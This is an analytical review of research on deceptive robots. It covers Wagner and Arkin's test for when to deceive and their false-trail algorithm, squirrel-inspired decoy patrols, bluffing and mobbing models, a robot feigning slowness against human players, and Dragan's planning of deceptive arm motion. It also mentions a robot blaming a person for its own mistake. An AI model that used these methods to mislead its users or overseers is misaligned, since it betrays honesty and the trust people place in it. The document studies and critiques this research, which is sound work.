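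Under the correspondence formula, whether the robot should deceive also depends on how much each party has at stake. Suppose the soldier in the two-corridor game has much less at stake than the robot, with outcomes of plus and minus 1 instead of 10. The robot still loses 10 if the soldier finds it, and their goals are still opposed. But correspondence rises from −1 to about −0.2, which no longer meets the test's condition for deception. The sizes of the outcomes therefore affect this test, even though choosing an action may only require comparing the cells.

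"Warranted" means only that deception is expected to benefit the deceiver, not that it is morally right. Like Bond and Robinson's definition, the test fits other-oriented deception poorly. A rescue robot and a panicking victim share the goal of keeping the victim alive, and if the matrix recorded only this goal, a calming lie would fail the test. The lie could pass if the matrix instead recorded what the victim wants at that moment, such as to run away.

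To estimate how much the test might help, Wagner and Arkin filled 1,000 two-by-two matrices with random numbers and had two programs choose actions from them. Of these, 191 met the conditions for deception. A deceiver that used the test received a significantly higher average outcome over all 1,000 than one that never deceived (p < 0.01), even when its deceptions worked only 80 percent of the time. But the programs exchanged no deceptive signals; the experimenters had the mark choose from a false matrix in all or 80 percent of the cases that warranted deception. The simulation therefore estimates the benefit of successful deception but does not show that a robot could achieve it. Because the matrices were random, the proportion of situations that meet the conditions may be quite different for real robots.

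### Choosing the false signal

Besides passing the test, the robot must use its partner model to find a false signal that will change what the mark does. In Wagner's earlier work, a robot built this model through repeated interaction. It recognised its partner by features such as height and hair colour, and updated its record of the partner's available actions and outcomes. The method worked only for partners whose preferences stayed the same.

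The model uses two matrices. The *true matrix* contains the outcomes the two parties would actually receive, and only the robot knows it. The *induced matrix* contains the outcomes the mark expects after receiving the false signal. If the robot hides in the left corridor, the true matrix gives the soldier +10 for searching left and −10 for searching centre or right. Muddy tracks to the centre are meant to induce a matrix in which the centre is worth +10 and the other corridors −10.

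In the corridor example, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. The robot checks that the situation warrants deception.
2. It finds the soldier's action that would be worst for the robot, which is searching the left corridor.
3. It works out what it would like the soldier to believe. To do this, it subtracts a constant from the soldier's outcome for searching left and adds a constant to the outcomes for searching centre and right. With both constants at 20, left falls from +10 to −10, while centre and right rise from −10 to +10.
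4. For each false signal it could send, it predicts how the signal would change the outcomes that the soldier expects.
5. It selects the signal whose predicted matrix comes closest to the desired one.
6. It sends the signal and hides. The soldier forms a belief about where the robot is and searches the corridor that seems best.

The desired matrix and the induced matrix do not have to be identical. In step 3, a search of the centre or the right would serve the robot equally well, but tracks to the centre make only the centre attractive to the soldier. The robot therefore needs to measure how close two matrices are. Wagner and Arkin first compared them cell by cell, but this gave differences that would not affect the soldier's choice as much weight as those that would. They then averaged the soldier's outcomes for each corridor over all the places the robot might be, and compared these averages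 instead.

For the prediction in step 4, the robot uses a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of several facts depend on one another. In this network, the robot's position influences where the soldier would find heat, sound and tracks. The robot can work backwards from these signals to predict where the soldier would think it is. In one of Wagner and Arkin's examples, all three signals come from the right corridor, and the network gives a probability of 0.931 that the robot is on the right and 0.0345 for each of the other corridors. The robot weights the soldier's outcomes by these probabilities and gets averages of about 2.9 for searching right and −3.1 for searching left or centre, so it predicts that the soldier will go right.

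A simple calculation shows how much a false trail could help the robot. The robot hides left. If it leaves no trail and the soldier chooses at random, its expected outcome is (−10 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 3.3. If it leaves tracks to the centre, and the soldier believes them with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise chooses at random, its expected outcome rises to 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 3.3, or about 8.3. These probabilities are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

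The benefit of the false trail depends on what a disbelieving soldier does. A soldier who recognises the tracks as a trick may rule out the centre and choose between left and right, which gives the robot an expected outcome of 0. If every disbelieving soldier did this, the trail would be better than no trail only when the probability of belief was above one third. Wagner and Arkin's experiments did not include a mark that could recognise the trick and rule out the false location.

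### The hide-and-seek experiments

Wagner and Arkin first tested the algorithm in their simulated games, in which the hider could question the seeker about its sensors. In each game, the hider chose one of three corridors at random and picked a false heat signature, sound or set of tracks to leave elsewhere. The seeker, which had one of eight combinations of sensors, including none, could search only one corridor.

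The hider's success rate rose from 78 percent (±5 percentage points) with no questions to 95 percent (±3) with three, a statistically significant increase. Wagner and Arkin report 30 runs for each number of questions. If each run were a single game, the margin around 78 percent would be about 15 points, so each run probably included several games.

The questions seem to have helped simply because the fuller partner model let the hider choose a signal that the seeker could detect. Suppose that all eight seeker types are equally common and that any signal a seeker can detect will fool it. Half of the types have any given sensor, so a hider that does not know the seeker's sensors fools half of the seekers. The others still miss it two times in three, so it escapes in 83 percent of games. A hider that knows the seeker's sensors can fool every type except the one with none, and escapes in 96 percent.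 The measured rates are close to these figures. The experiment did not test whether knowing what a mark expects or distrusts also helps.

Wagner and Arkin then tested the algorithm with real robots. The hider and the seeker were both Rovios, small wheeled robots with a camera on an extendable neck. Coloured markers stood along the paths to three hiding places, and the hider usually knocked some of them over on its way. To mislead the seeker, it drove towards one hiding place, knocked over the markers it would normally hit on the way there, then turned away and hid somewhere else.

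To learn what the fallen markers meant, each robot drove to every hiding place ten times before the trials and recorded which markers fell. The hider knocked over the red marker, and no others, on all ten trips to the centre, so a fallen red marker became its signal for the centre. The seeker knocked over the red marker on only half of its trips there, but according to its records, the centre was still the most likely hiding place when only the red marker was down. The deception could therefore work even though the hider's understanding of the signals did not exactly match the seeker's.

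The deception succeeded in 15 of 20 trials. All five failures happened because the hider did not produce the intended pattern of fallen markers. In two, it tried to signal that it had gone to the centre but missed every marker. A trip to the right often left all the markers standing, so the seeker probably concluded that the hider had gone right. In the other three, the hider accidentally gave away its real position by knocking over a marker. It also produced the wrong pattern in two of the successful trials, but escaped by chance.

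The overall success rate of 75 percent is weak evidence for the method, because a hider could expect to escape a random search 67 percent of the time. The 13 trials in which the hider produced the right pattern are more convincing. It escaped in all of them, which would happen by luck only about once in 200 sets of 13 random searches. In this test, the hider was caught only when its driving failed to produce the right pattern, but the seeker was programmed to always trust the markers.

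### Decoy visits by a squirrel robot

Biologists observed decoy visits in tree squirrels, which store food in many places and return to check on it. Shim and Arkin, in *Biologically-Inspired Deceptive Behavior for a Robot*, turned this observation into a program for a robot that stores and guards supplies. The program consists of states, in which the robot behaves in a particular way, and triggers that switch it between them. There are three main states:

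- *Caching.* The robot wanders until it finds an item, picks it up and takes it to one of several stores, which it selects using preset probabilities. It repeats this until any store holds more than a set number of items, and then begins to patrol.
- *True patrol.* The robot travels between its full stores. It visits well-stocked ones more often and stays for one second per item.
- *False patrol.* The robot travels between empty sites and waits at each for a while, as if it were checking on supplies. It chooses the next empty site at random, with equal probabilities.

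During a true patrol, the probability that the robot goes to a particular store next is the number of items there divided by the total number of items in all stores except the one it is leaving. In Shim and Arkin's example, three stores hold 10, 1 and 1 items. From the first store, the robot is equally likely to go to either of the others. From the second, it goes to the first with probability 10/11, or about 0.9, and to the third with probability of about 0.1.

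The robot begins its deception when it sees a competitor. *Robot Deception and Squirrel Behavior*, by Shim and Arkin, describes the version for real robots in more detail. In this version, the competitor carries an orange ball, and when the squirrel robot's camera detects orange, the robot switches from the full stores to the empty sites. It goes back to the full stores when it no longer sees the competitor. Real squirrels also move their food after a theft, but the robot's program has no state for this.

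The competitor is another robot with an equally simple program. It wanders until it sees the squirrel robot, then times how long the squirrel robot stays in one place. If the stay exceeds a threshold (three seconds in the tests with real robots), the competitor treats the place as a store and goes there to steal. Otherwise, it keeps wandering. Decoy visits work because the competitor cannot tell a long wait at an empty site from a long wait at a full one. They are needed partly because the squirrel robot waits longest at its fullest stores during its true patrol, which shows the competitor where to look.

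Shim and Arkin ran 30 simulations with decoy visits and 30 without, using three full stores and three empty sites. They measured how long it took the competitor to find a full store and begin stealing:

| | Average time until theft | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| With decoy visits | 10.4 minutes | 3.04 minutes |
| Without decoy visits | 7.69 minutes | 2.91 minutes |

The decoy visits delayed the theft by 2.7 minutes on average, or about 35 percent, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0009). Individual results varied a great deal. Shim and Arkin list the times for the first ten trials, and in three of these the competitor found a store sooner with decoy visits than without. Arkin was not surprised that the deception delayed the discovery.

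The tests with real robots used two Pioneers, a common wheeled research robot. They skipped the caching stage and began with supplies already in two stores. In the first test, a person steered the competitor towards the squirrel robot, which switched to visiting the empty sites as intended. In the second, the competitor acted on its own. Shim and Arkin set time limits from one to ten minutes and ran five trials at each limit, both with and without deception. The table gives the number of trials in which the competitor found a full store in time.

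| Time limit | With decoy visits | Without decoy visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2 minutes | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 3 minutes | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 4 minutes | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 5 of 5 at each limit | 5 of 5 at each limit |

The decoy visits made a difference only at time limits of three and four minutes. Shim and Arkin conclude that the algorithm works on real robots, and the results point in the same direction as the simulation. But with only five trials per condition, a difference of two against five could easily be due to chance. Even if the effect is real, the robot only delayed the theft, since the competitor found a full store in every trial with a limit of five minutes or more.

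A delay may still be useful. IEEE Spectrum quotes Arkin as suggesting that a robot guarding ammunition could deceive people or machines in this way until reinforcements arrive. A delay of two or three minutes would help only if the reinforcements were already close. The robot starts its false patrol only when it sees a competitor, so it must also notice the enemy before the enemy has watched it visit a full store.

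### Reasoning about the mark or following a rule

Wagner and Arkin's robot can adapt its deception to its pursuer. It can make a noise to mislead a pursuer that can hear but not see, or leave tracks to mislead one that can see but not hear. To do this, it needs an outcome matrix, a partner model and a set of false signals. Shim and Arkin's robot needs only to recognise a competitor and know where its own full stores and empty sites are. It makes the same decoy visits whether or not the competitor is watching.

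The squirrel robot's rule still relies on its programmers' assumptions about the mark. One is that anyone who looks like a competitor wants the supplies. Competition for supplies usually involves both dependence and conflict, so the sight of a competitor can replace Wagner and Arkin's test. The rule also assumes that the competitor takes a long stay as a sign of supplies. A competitor that looked only for stays of more than ten seconds would ignore five-second decoy visits. A robot with an accurate partner model could calculate how long to wait, but if the model was wrong, the calculation would be no better than an unsuitable rule.

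The experiments cannot show which approach works better, because Wagner and Arkin counted how often a hider escaped a single search, while Shim and Arkin measured how long supplies remained safe. Nobody gave both robots the same task or tested the squirrel robot's rule against competitors that interpreted its behaviour in different ways.

Both models were also tested against very trusting marks. Each game of hide-and-seek was a single encounter, so the mark could not learn from earlier games. The squirrel robot's competitor could meet several decoys in one trial, but it was not programmed to rely less on long stays after finding an empty site. A mark that learned from earlier rounds could discount such signals or even use them to find the robot.

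None of these experiments used a person as the target of deception, although both models could be used against people. A human soldier might suspect a trick, follow a hunch or ask a colleague to search another corridor, but the three-by-three matrix includes none of these actions. The designers also set many of the values by hand, including the outcomes of plus and minus 10, the thresholds for deception and the competitor's three-second limit. Wagner and Arkin call for psychological experiments to find out whether people would deceive in the same situations in which their test recommends it.

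## Feigning strength and hiding ability

A robot can use false trails and decoy visits to mislead others about where something is. It can also pretend to be stronger or weaker than it is. Roboticists' work on feigned strength, or *bluffing*, draws on a debate in biology about why animals' signals of strength are mostly honest.

### Costly signals and bluffs

Amotz and Avishag Zahavi's *handicap principle* explains honest signals by the burden they place on the animal that sends them. A gazelle that notices a wolf may leap high into the air before it runs. A fast gazelle can spare the energy and time this wastes but a slow one cannot, so a wolf that sees the leap has reason to look for easier prey. As Arkin summarises it, the original principle held that all animal signals must be honest if they burden the sender enough.

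For example, suppose a display of strength wins an animal food worth 10 units of energy. Displaying uses 4 units if the animal is strong and would use 12 if it is weak. A strong animal gains 6 units by displaying, while a weak one would lose 2 even if every rival believed it. So only strong animals display, and rivals can trust the display.

Some animals bluff. Pairs of Australian magpie-larks sing duets to warn rivals away from their territory. Williams reports in *Robotic Birds Help Decode Avian Deception* that the researcher Pawel Rek once heard such a duet and found that the male was singing both parts while the female sat on a nest in a nearby tree.

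Johnstone and Grafen argued in 1993 that a signalling system can remain stable despite some bluffing. A simplified example, not taken from their model, shows why. A rival gains 10 by attacking a bluffer but loses 30 by attacking an animal that is as strong as it appears. On average, the rival gains by attacking only if more than three quarters of the animals that display are bluffing. Below that level, it does better not to attack, even though bluffers sometimes fool it.

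### When a bluff pays

Whether a bluff pays depends on four quantities. *B* is the benefit if the bluff works, *c* is the cost of sending the signal, *L* is the loss if the other party challenges the bluffer, and *q* is the probability of a challenge. If a party that does not bluff gains and loses nothing, bluffing pays when

(1 − q)B > qL + c

Equivalently, q must be below (B − c)/(B + L). With a benefit of 10, a loss of 30 and a signal cost of 1, the limit is 9/40, or 0.225. On average, the bluffer gains 5 if the mark challenges one bluff in ten and loses 3 if it challenges three in ten.

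The limit changes with the stakes:

| Situation | Bluffing pays if q is below |
|---|---|
| B = 10, L = 30, c = 1 | 0.225 |
| The loss falls to 10 | 0.45 |
| The signal cost rises to 5 | 0.125 |
| The signal cost rises to 10 | Bluffing never pays |
| Not bluffing brings a certain loss of 10 | 0.475 |

The fourth row illustrates the handicap principle, since a signal that takes as much from the sender as it can win deters bluffers even if nobody ever challenges them. The last row is closest to the military case. In Machine Design's *Developing Deception in Robots and Intelligent Machines*, Arkin suggests that a threatened robot might pretend it can fight, because admitting weakness risks capture or destruction. A bluff that would be reckless for a robot in no danger can make sense for one that expects to lose anyway.

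The probability of a challenge also depends on how common bluffing is. If bluffs become frequent enough that rivals benefit from testing them, rivals test more often and bluffers gain less. A robot that used a fixed value of q would miss this effect.

### Bluffing in a mob

In *Mobbing Behavior and Deceit and Its Role in Bio-inspired Autonomous Robotic Agents*, Davis and Arkin (2012) simulated bluffing among Arabian babblers, songbirds that live in groups in the Israeli desert. Babblers sometimes mob a predator, gathering around it and harassing it until it gives up. According to Arkin, mobbing was an original case study for the handicap principle. Davis (2012) says in a technical report with the same title that the simulation is based on Grafen's model of dishonesty.

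The encounter has the following logic:

1. A predator threatens the birds, and some of them form a mob.
2. A weak bird, which the predator could easily catch, may join the mob too. By joining, it feigns strength.
3. The mob's harassment frustrates the predator, and it takes a mob of a certain minimum size to frustrate it enough.
4. If the mob reaches that size, the predator flees without attacking any of its members. If the mob is too small, the predator can attack, and a bluffer is likely to pay heavily.

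Davis and Arkin compared mortality in mobs of different sizes, with and without bluffers, and at different costs of bluffing. Deception was the best strategy when the bluffers brought the mob up to the minimum size. In smaller mobs, complete honesty gave the lowest mortality. At lower costs of bluffing, adding bluffers could reduce mortality even when the predator attacked.

Suppose a predator flees from a mob of six birds. If a weak bird joins five strong ones, the predator flees and they all survive. If the weak bird joins only three, the predator stays, and the weak bird is an easy target that would have been safer elsewhere.

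The bluffer's condition explains the difference, because the weak bird's arrival can change the probability of an attack. When the weak bird is the sixth member, this probability falls to zero, and the bird gains by joining if the benefit exceeds the cost of the signal. When it is the fourth, an attack is still likely and the bird risks the full loss, L. The "cost of bluffing" that Davis and Arkin varied seems to correspond mainly to L, since Arkin explains the result for small mobs by the high punishment for bluffing.

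A robot using this strategy would have to know how many others had joined and how many it takes to drive the opponent off. A mistake could lead to a large loss. With the values used above (B = 10, L = 30, c = 1), and assuming that the predator always catches the bluffer if the mob is too small, the robot should join only if it is more than 77.5 percent sure that joining will make the mob large enough.

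Real predators probably have no such exact limit. *Do Arabian babblers play mixed strategies in a “volunteer's dilemma”?* describes how babblers respond to an alarm call warning of a raptor. Each bird either flees to shelter or exposes itself and calls towards the raptor, and if enough birds call, they are likely to deter it. This is a *volunteer's dilemma*, a game in which everyone benefits if enough players take a risk, but each would prefer others to take it. The raptor learns from these calls that the birds have noticed it, which is true even when the caller is weak. It may therefore leave because it has lost the advantage of surprise, without overestimating any bird's strength.

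In other birds too, larger mobs are more likely to repel a predator, and each member runs a lower risk of injury or death, according to the British Ornithologists' Union. The ability to judge a mob's size would help a bird decide whether to join, but biologists have studied this ability in only a few species.

The choice of mortality as the measure also matters for a robot that decides for itself, because group mortality can fall while the bluffers' own risk rises. At the minimum size there is no conflict, because the predator attacks nobody in the mob. When the predator does attack a mob, a strategy that saves lives overall may still be bad for the weak member that bluffs.

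The target of the deception in these simulations was a predator, and nobody tested the strategy on a person. Davis thought the strategy was promising for military use, but a human opponent might shoot from a distance or test the robots one at a time instead of getting frustrated and leaving.

It is also unclear whether the model ever ran on robots. Georgia Tech described the work as a "simulation and demo", and Arkin wrote in 2012 that his team was transferring the simulation results to its robots for further evaluation. In the abstract of a later talk, Arkin (2013) promised "simulation and robotic results" for a group of animal-inspired models that included mobbing, but he did not specify which had been tested on robots. There seem to be no published results of a robot mobbing test.

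### Hiding ability

A robot may also gain by appearing weaker than it is. For example, an opponent that underestimates the robot's speed may leave too little time to react. The handicap principle relies on a slow robot being unable to imitate a fast one, so it offers little protection against a fast robot, which can easily move slowly. Challenging the robot would expose a bluff but not hidden ability, because the robot can fail on purpose.

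While it hides its ability, the robot gives up whatever it could have achieved at full speed, and it may attract attacks that a show of strength would have deterred. It can usually surprise the same opponent only once, because the opponent then knows what it can do.

Kazunori Terada and Akira Ito of Gifu University in Japan had a robot hide its ability from 20 people in a 2010 experiment. *Can Humans Be Deceived by a Robot?* (Terada and Ito, 2011) describes the game they used, Darumasan ga Koronda, a children's game that resembles "red light, green light". One player chants the name of the game while the others creep forward, then turns round to catch anyone still moving. The robot began slowly to make the human player believe that it was unintelligent and could neither chant nor move quickly. It then suddenly sped up. A player who has timed their steps to a slow chant has little chance of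 stopping in time for a fast one.

Esposito and colleagues list three statements that Terada and Ito used to measure the effect:

- "You were outwitted by the robot."
- The robot moved regularly.
- The robot's motion was predictable.

Participants felt more outwitted and found the robot's motion less predictable. Terada and Ito tested these two changes with a t-test. Esposito and colleagues report the direction of the changes but not their size, and they give no separate result for regularity.

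The experiment is rare in this field because the robot's target was human. But the statements measure how people felt about the change of speed, not how fast they had thought the robot could move before it. A person completely fooled by the slow movement would have felt deceived only once the robot sped up, and would never have felt deceived if it had stayed slow.

### Whether surprise explains the result

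Predictability fell as the feeling of being outwitted rose, so the participants may simply have been reporting surprise. *HAI for Deceiving People* (Terada and Ito, 2011), a conference paper on human-agent interaction (HAI), discusses how surprise and deception are related. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two ways of predicting behaviour. In the *design stance*, people explain a thing by its function and the rules it follows, as they would a chair or a vending machine. In the *intentional stance*, they explain it by what it wants, believes and intends.

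People normally take the design stance towards a robot, Terada and Ito argue. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. The robot does something that conflicts with a person's prediction, which surprises the person.
2. The person can keep the design stance and conclude that they had misunderstood the robot's rules, or that it has broken down.
3. If neither explanation works, the person attributes an intention to the robot.
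4. Deception means causing someone's mistake on purpose, so a person who feels deceived must have attributed an intention.

On this account, surprise alone cannot explain why someone feels deceived, because a surprised person could equally decide that the robot was faulty. The Yale robot that cheated at rock-paper-scissors provides some support, because people interpreted its two unexpected acts differently. Those who saw it change its hand gesture tended to call this cheating, while those who heard it announce the wrong result more often thought it had made a mistake.

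Terada and Ito also cite brain-imaging studies that link surprise with reasoning about intentions. In one, people watched someone lift a box of unexpected weight. In another, a person walked behind a screen and took unusually long to reappear. Both events increased activity in the superior temporal sulcus, a part of the brain associated with understanding other minds. However, the videos showed humans, not robots, and Terada and Ito acknowledge that the studies did not directly test whether surprise leads people to attribute intentions. They knew of no study that had explicitly tested this for robots and present it as a hypothesis.

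The fourth step is the weak point for the questionnaire. Participants who agreed that the robot had outwitted them may have meant that it planned to trick them, or only that it surprised them or that they lost, and this was the closest available statement. People can use such language without attributing a plan, as when they say that a jar lid has defeated them.

A better test would compare equally surprising changes in speed, only some of which help the robot. One group could play a robot that suddenly speeds up when this helps it win, and another group a robot that changes speed just as suddenly when the change gives it no advantage. If both groups felt equally outwitted, surprise would be enough to explain the feeling. If only the first group did, the participants were probably responding to an apparent purpose. Asking participants to estimate the robot's top speed just before the change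 would show whether the slow start had given them a false belief.

### Overstated ability with human marks

There is very little evidence on whether robots can bluff people. None of the 16 studies that Esposito and colleagues reviewed had a robot feign strength, and research from 2025 and 2026 does not seem to have filled the gap. They finished their searches for "deception" and "robot" or "robotic" in March 2024, and included only studies that explicitly called the robot's behaviour deceptive. They may therefore have missed experiments in which a robot sounds more confident than it should, for example in research on trust or reliability.

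Such experiments would not necessarily involve bluffing, because a robot may overstate its ability by mistake. Under the definition in *AI Deception*, the survey by Chen and colleagues, a signal is deceptive only if the receiver's belief differs from the sender's. This excludes a robot that claims to be 95 percent sure of an answer because its own estimate is wrong. If the robot calculates a 60 percent chance of being right but announces 95 percent, it is being deceptive, provided that it could also gain from the receiver's response.

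The closest experiment in Esposito and colleagues' review is by Wijnen, Coenen and Grzyb, who in 2017 had a robot deny its mistake and blame the person working with it. The 14 participants, aged 18 to 30, then gave the robot significantly fewer tokens in a game that measured trust. They rated it as less trustworthy, friendly, kind and responsible, but their ratings of its intelligence did not change significantly. The robot concealed a failure and did not claim any new ability, so this is only indirect evidence about bluffing. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in perceived intelligence.

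Because exposure reduces trust, L, the loss after a challenge, may be larger for a robot that works with the same person every day and needs that person to believe its honest messages too. With a benefit of 10, a signal cost of 1 and a one-in-ten chance of a challenge, a bluff is worthwhile only if L is below 80. If the immediate loss from exposure is 30, bluffing stops being worthwhile once the lost value of future honest messages reaches 50. Repeated bluffing also makes exposure likely. At the same rate of challenge, a robot that bluffs ten times has about a 65 percent chance of being challenged at least once.

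These figures are illustrative. To estimate the real ones, an experiment could have a robot tell some participants its true chance of success and others an inflated one, then record how often participants relied on the robot, how often they checked its claim, and how they treated the robot after it failed.

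## Feints in a robot's movement toward a goal

People can often tell what a robot is reaching for before it gets there, because its path points towards the object. A feint uses a misleading path to make them guess wrong. In *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014), Anca Dragan, Rachel Holladay and Siddhartha Srinivasa of Carnegie Mellon University worked out how a robot can plan a feint. They extended the work in *Deceptive robot motion* (2015). They define deceptive motion as motion that tricks an observer into believing the robot is not moving towards its actual goal. In their experiments, the observer was always a person.

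### How people make a robot feint

Dragan and colleagues first had people design the deceptive movements. Six volunteers aged 19 to 67 and a senior animation designer placed points on a screen to draw paths for a simple robot character. The character had no eyes or face, so it could deceive only by moving. In the basic scene, two possible goals stood close together at the same distance from the start. Other scenes changed the scale, the distances or the real goal, lined up one goal in front of the other, or added a third goal.

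The volunteers first drew the path they would normally expect, and all of them drew a straight line. They then drew a deceptive path and explained it. Dragan and colleagues identified the strategies from these explanations, and two coders sorted the paths by strategy. The coders agreed well (Cohen's kappa was 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). In the nine scenes with two goals, the volunteers used four strategies:

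- *Exaggerating* (67 percent of paths). The robot swings towards the decoy goal, the one it does not intend to reach, and turns to the real goal late.
- *Switching* (14 percent). The robot veers towards one goal, then the other, and so on.
- *Going straight to the decoy* (7 percent). The robot moves to the decoy as if it were the real goal, without exaggerating, and then goes to the real one.
- *Staying ambiguous* (about 5 percent). The robot keeps between the goals for as long as it can.

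In Bell and Whaley's terms, exaggerating is decoying, switching is dazzling and staying ambiguous is masking. The remaining paths followed other strategies, such as making the robot move as if it were broken.

The percentages come from only six people. If each drew one path per scene, there were 54 paths, and 5 percent is about three of them. The volunteers also changed strategy from scene to scene to try something new, so the figures do not show which strategy each person thought would work best.

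Most of the exaggerated paths went over the top of the decoy, and many circled it first, which some volunteers called "hovering". The animator's robot moved sideways until it was in line with the decoy, headed for it, and turned away just before reaching it. The animator also drew a path that stayed ambiguous for most of the way and then wavered between the goals. He thought this path was less deceptive, because an observer would believe the robot was heading for the wrong goal for less time and with less confidence.

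The volunteers disagreed about how fast the robot should move. Most wanted it to dart to the real goal at the end, before anyone could react. Others pointed out that fast movement looks deliberate, and wanted the robot to move slowly so that it would seem unsure where it was going.

### From part of a path to a probability

To plan a feint by itself, a robot must predict what a person will conclude from the part of the path seen so far. Dragan and colleagues assume that the observer expects efficient movement, as the volunteers' straight lines suggest. Psychologists call this expectation the principle of rational action. Studies of infants support it, since infants show surprise when an action does not fit its apparent goal. In Dragan and colleagues' model, the observer considers each possible goal and judges how efficient the movement so far would be if the robot were going there.

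The model expresses the inference as a formula:

P(G | ξ from S to Q) = (1/Z) × [exp(−C[ξ from S to Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))] × P(G)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *ξ* (the Greek letter xi) is the robot's path, and ξ(t) is its position on the path at time t.
- *S* is the starting position and *Q* the current one.
- *G* is one of the candidate goals.
- *C* is the cost of a path or part of a path. Efficient paths have low costs.
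- *V_G(Q)* is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G, and *V_G(S)* is the lowest possible cost of getting there from the start.
- *P(G)* is the prior, the probability that the observer gave to G before the robot moved.
- *Z* is a number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.
- *exp(x)* is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

The numerator contains the cost of the movement so far plus the lowest possible cost of finishing it at G. The denominator contains the cost of going directly to G. If the total in the numerator is much higher than the direct cost, the observer concludes that G is probably not the goal.

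Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, her doctoral thesis, derives the formula in four steps:

1. The observer expects the robot's path to have a certain average cost and assumes nothing else about it. The least biased probability distribution that fits this expectation makes a path's probability proportional to exp(−C), so costly paths are exponentially less likely.
2. The probability of seeing the partial path if the goal is G is the total probability of all paths that begin this way and end at G, divided by the total probability of all paths from S to G.
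3. Adding up so many paths takes too long for an arm with many joints. The robot therefore approximates each total from the cheapest path alone, which works especially well if the cost function is quadratic.
4. Bayes' rule converts the probability of the path given the goal into the probability of the goal given the path.

Dragan and colleagues define the cost C as half the squared speed, added up over the whole movement. A straight line at constant speed has the lowest cost, which matches the paths the volunteers expected.

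The cost of the movement so far is the same whichever goal the observer considers, so it cancels out. The probability the observer assigns to each goal is then proportional to exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) × P(G), so the movement affects the observer's belief only through how much closer it has brought the robot to each goal. A robot that circled the decoy several times would therefore leave its observer with the same belief as one that went straight to the same spot.

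### A worked example

This example simplifies the model by using path length as the cost. The robot starts at (0, 0). Its real goal is at (3, 4) and the decoy is at (−3, 4), so both are 5 units away. The observer initially considers them equally likely to be the goal.

Suppose the robot moves straight towards the decoy and reaches (−1.5, 2), halfway there. It is now 2.5 units from the decoy, which is 2.5 units closer than at the start, and about 4.92 units from the real goal, which is only 0.08 units closer. The decoy is therefore exp(4.92 − 2.5), or about 11.3, times as likely as the real goal, with a probability of 11.3/12.3, or about 92 percent.

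| Robot's position | Distance to decoy | Distance to real goal | Probability of decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 2) | 2.00 | 6.32 | 99% |
| (−1.5, 2) | 2.50 | 4.92 | 92% |
| (0, 2) | 3.61 | 3.61 | 50% |
| (1.5, 2) | 4.92 | 2.50 | 8% |

The top row shows why the strategy involves exaggeration. The point (−3, 2) is off the direct path to the decoy, but it is so far from the real goal that the observer is even more convinced the robot is heading for the decoy.

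If the robot turns at (−1.5, 2) and goes straight to the real goal, its path is 7.42 units long, about 48 percent longer than the direct one. The observer thinks the decoy is the more likely goal until the robot crosses the centre line, 56 percent of the way along this path. An ambiguous path that goes up the centre to (0, 2) and then turns to the real goal is only 12 percent longer than the direct one, but it never makes the observer favour the decoy.

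The effect of the move also depends on the observer's prior belief. If the observer had started out 80 percent sure of the real goal, the same move to (−1.5, 2) would raise the probability of the decoy from 20 to about 74 percent.

### Turning a strategy into a path

Each strategy has its own *objective*, a score for whole paths that the robot tries to maximize or minimize. The integral sign ∫ means adding up over the duration of the movement, and "seen" means the path up to time t.

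| Strategy | Objective |
|---|---|
| Exaggerating | Maximise ∫ P(G_decoy given seen) dt |
| Switching | Maximise ∫ P(σ(t) given seen) dt |
| Ambiguous | Minimise ∫ \|P(G_actual given seen) − P(G_other given seen)\| dt |

G_actual is the real goal. In the switching objective, σ(t) specifies which goal the robot should suggest at each moment. Dragan and colleagues had the robot suggest the decoy in the first and third quarters of the movement and the real goal in the second and fourth. In the ambiguous objective, G_other is the competing goal, and a perfectly ambiguous path scores 0.

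With only two goals, making the decoy seem as likely as possible also makes the real goal seem as unlikely as possible. According to the model, exaggerating the movement toward the decoy should deceive best, because an ambiguous path leaves the observer giving each goal a probability of about 50 percent, and a switching path reveals the real goal part of the time.

The robot finds the path by functional gradient descent, a method that improves a whole path in small steps:

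1. It begins with the efficient path to the real goal, stored as a fixed number of positions at equal intervals of time.
2. For each position, it calculates which small shift would most improve the objective. For an exaggerated path, this is a shift that brings the robot closer to the decoy or takes it further from the real goal.
3. It changes the path slightly in that direction. The method spreads each change over the neighbouring positions so that the path stays smooth, and a separate term keeps the robot away from obstacles.
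4. It repeats the calculation with the new path until further changes bring little improvement.

The resulting path curves towards the decoy and back to the real goal, like the volunteers' shorter exaggerated paths, without anyone having to program the curve itself. But the smoothing makes sharp turns difficult, and the animator's feint depended on them, so the model could not produce his strategy of lining up with the decoy. It also has no way to represent hovering.

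In her thesis, Dragan mainly uses the same calculation to plan *legible* motion, which reveals the robot's real goal as early and clearly as possible. A robot can also use it to check whether an ordinary movement would accidentally mislead someone.

### Whether people were deceived

Dragan and colleagues tested the paths on people recruited online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each participant watched only one video, which stopped partway through the movement, then guessed the robot's goal and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, so nobody could learn from earlier feints. The 2015 article also has a study with repeated rounds, which allowed participants to learn from earlier feints.

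In an experiment with the on-screen robot, 234 people saw either a straight path to the real goal or an exaggerated path created by a volunteer, the animator or the model. All three exaggerated paths deceived significantly more people than the straight one. The model's path fooled people well in the early and middle parts of the movement, but by the last stopping point 65 percent of viewers guessed the real goal. Some noticed that the robot had turned at the last second. The volunteer's hovering path remained deceptive for longest, even though the observer in the model would ignore its circling.

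The model's path did almost as well as the animator's at deceiving people. Dragan and colleagues tested whether the two were equivalent to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 (nobody was deceived) to 1 (everyone was). The result was marginal (p = 0.07) and did not meet the usual standard for showing equivalence.

Another experiment, with 313 people, compared the model's three strategies at six points along the path. Exaggerating worked best, as the model predicted, followed by staying ambiguous and then switching. But the ambiguous path deceived more people than the model predicted. Many were confident that the robot was heading for one goal when it was moving straight up the middle. People who saw the switching path judged the robot's goal by its latest movement or by the side on which it had spent more time. The model does not account for the time spent on each side.

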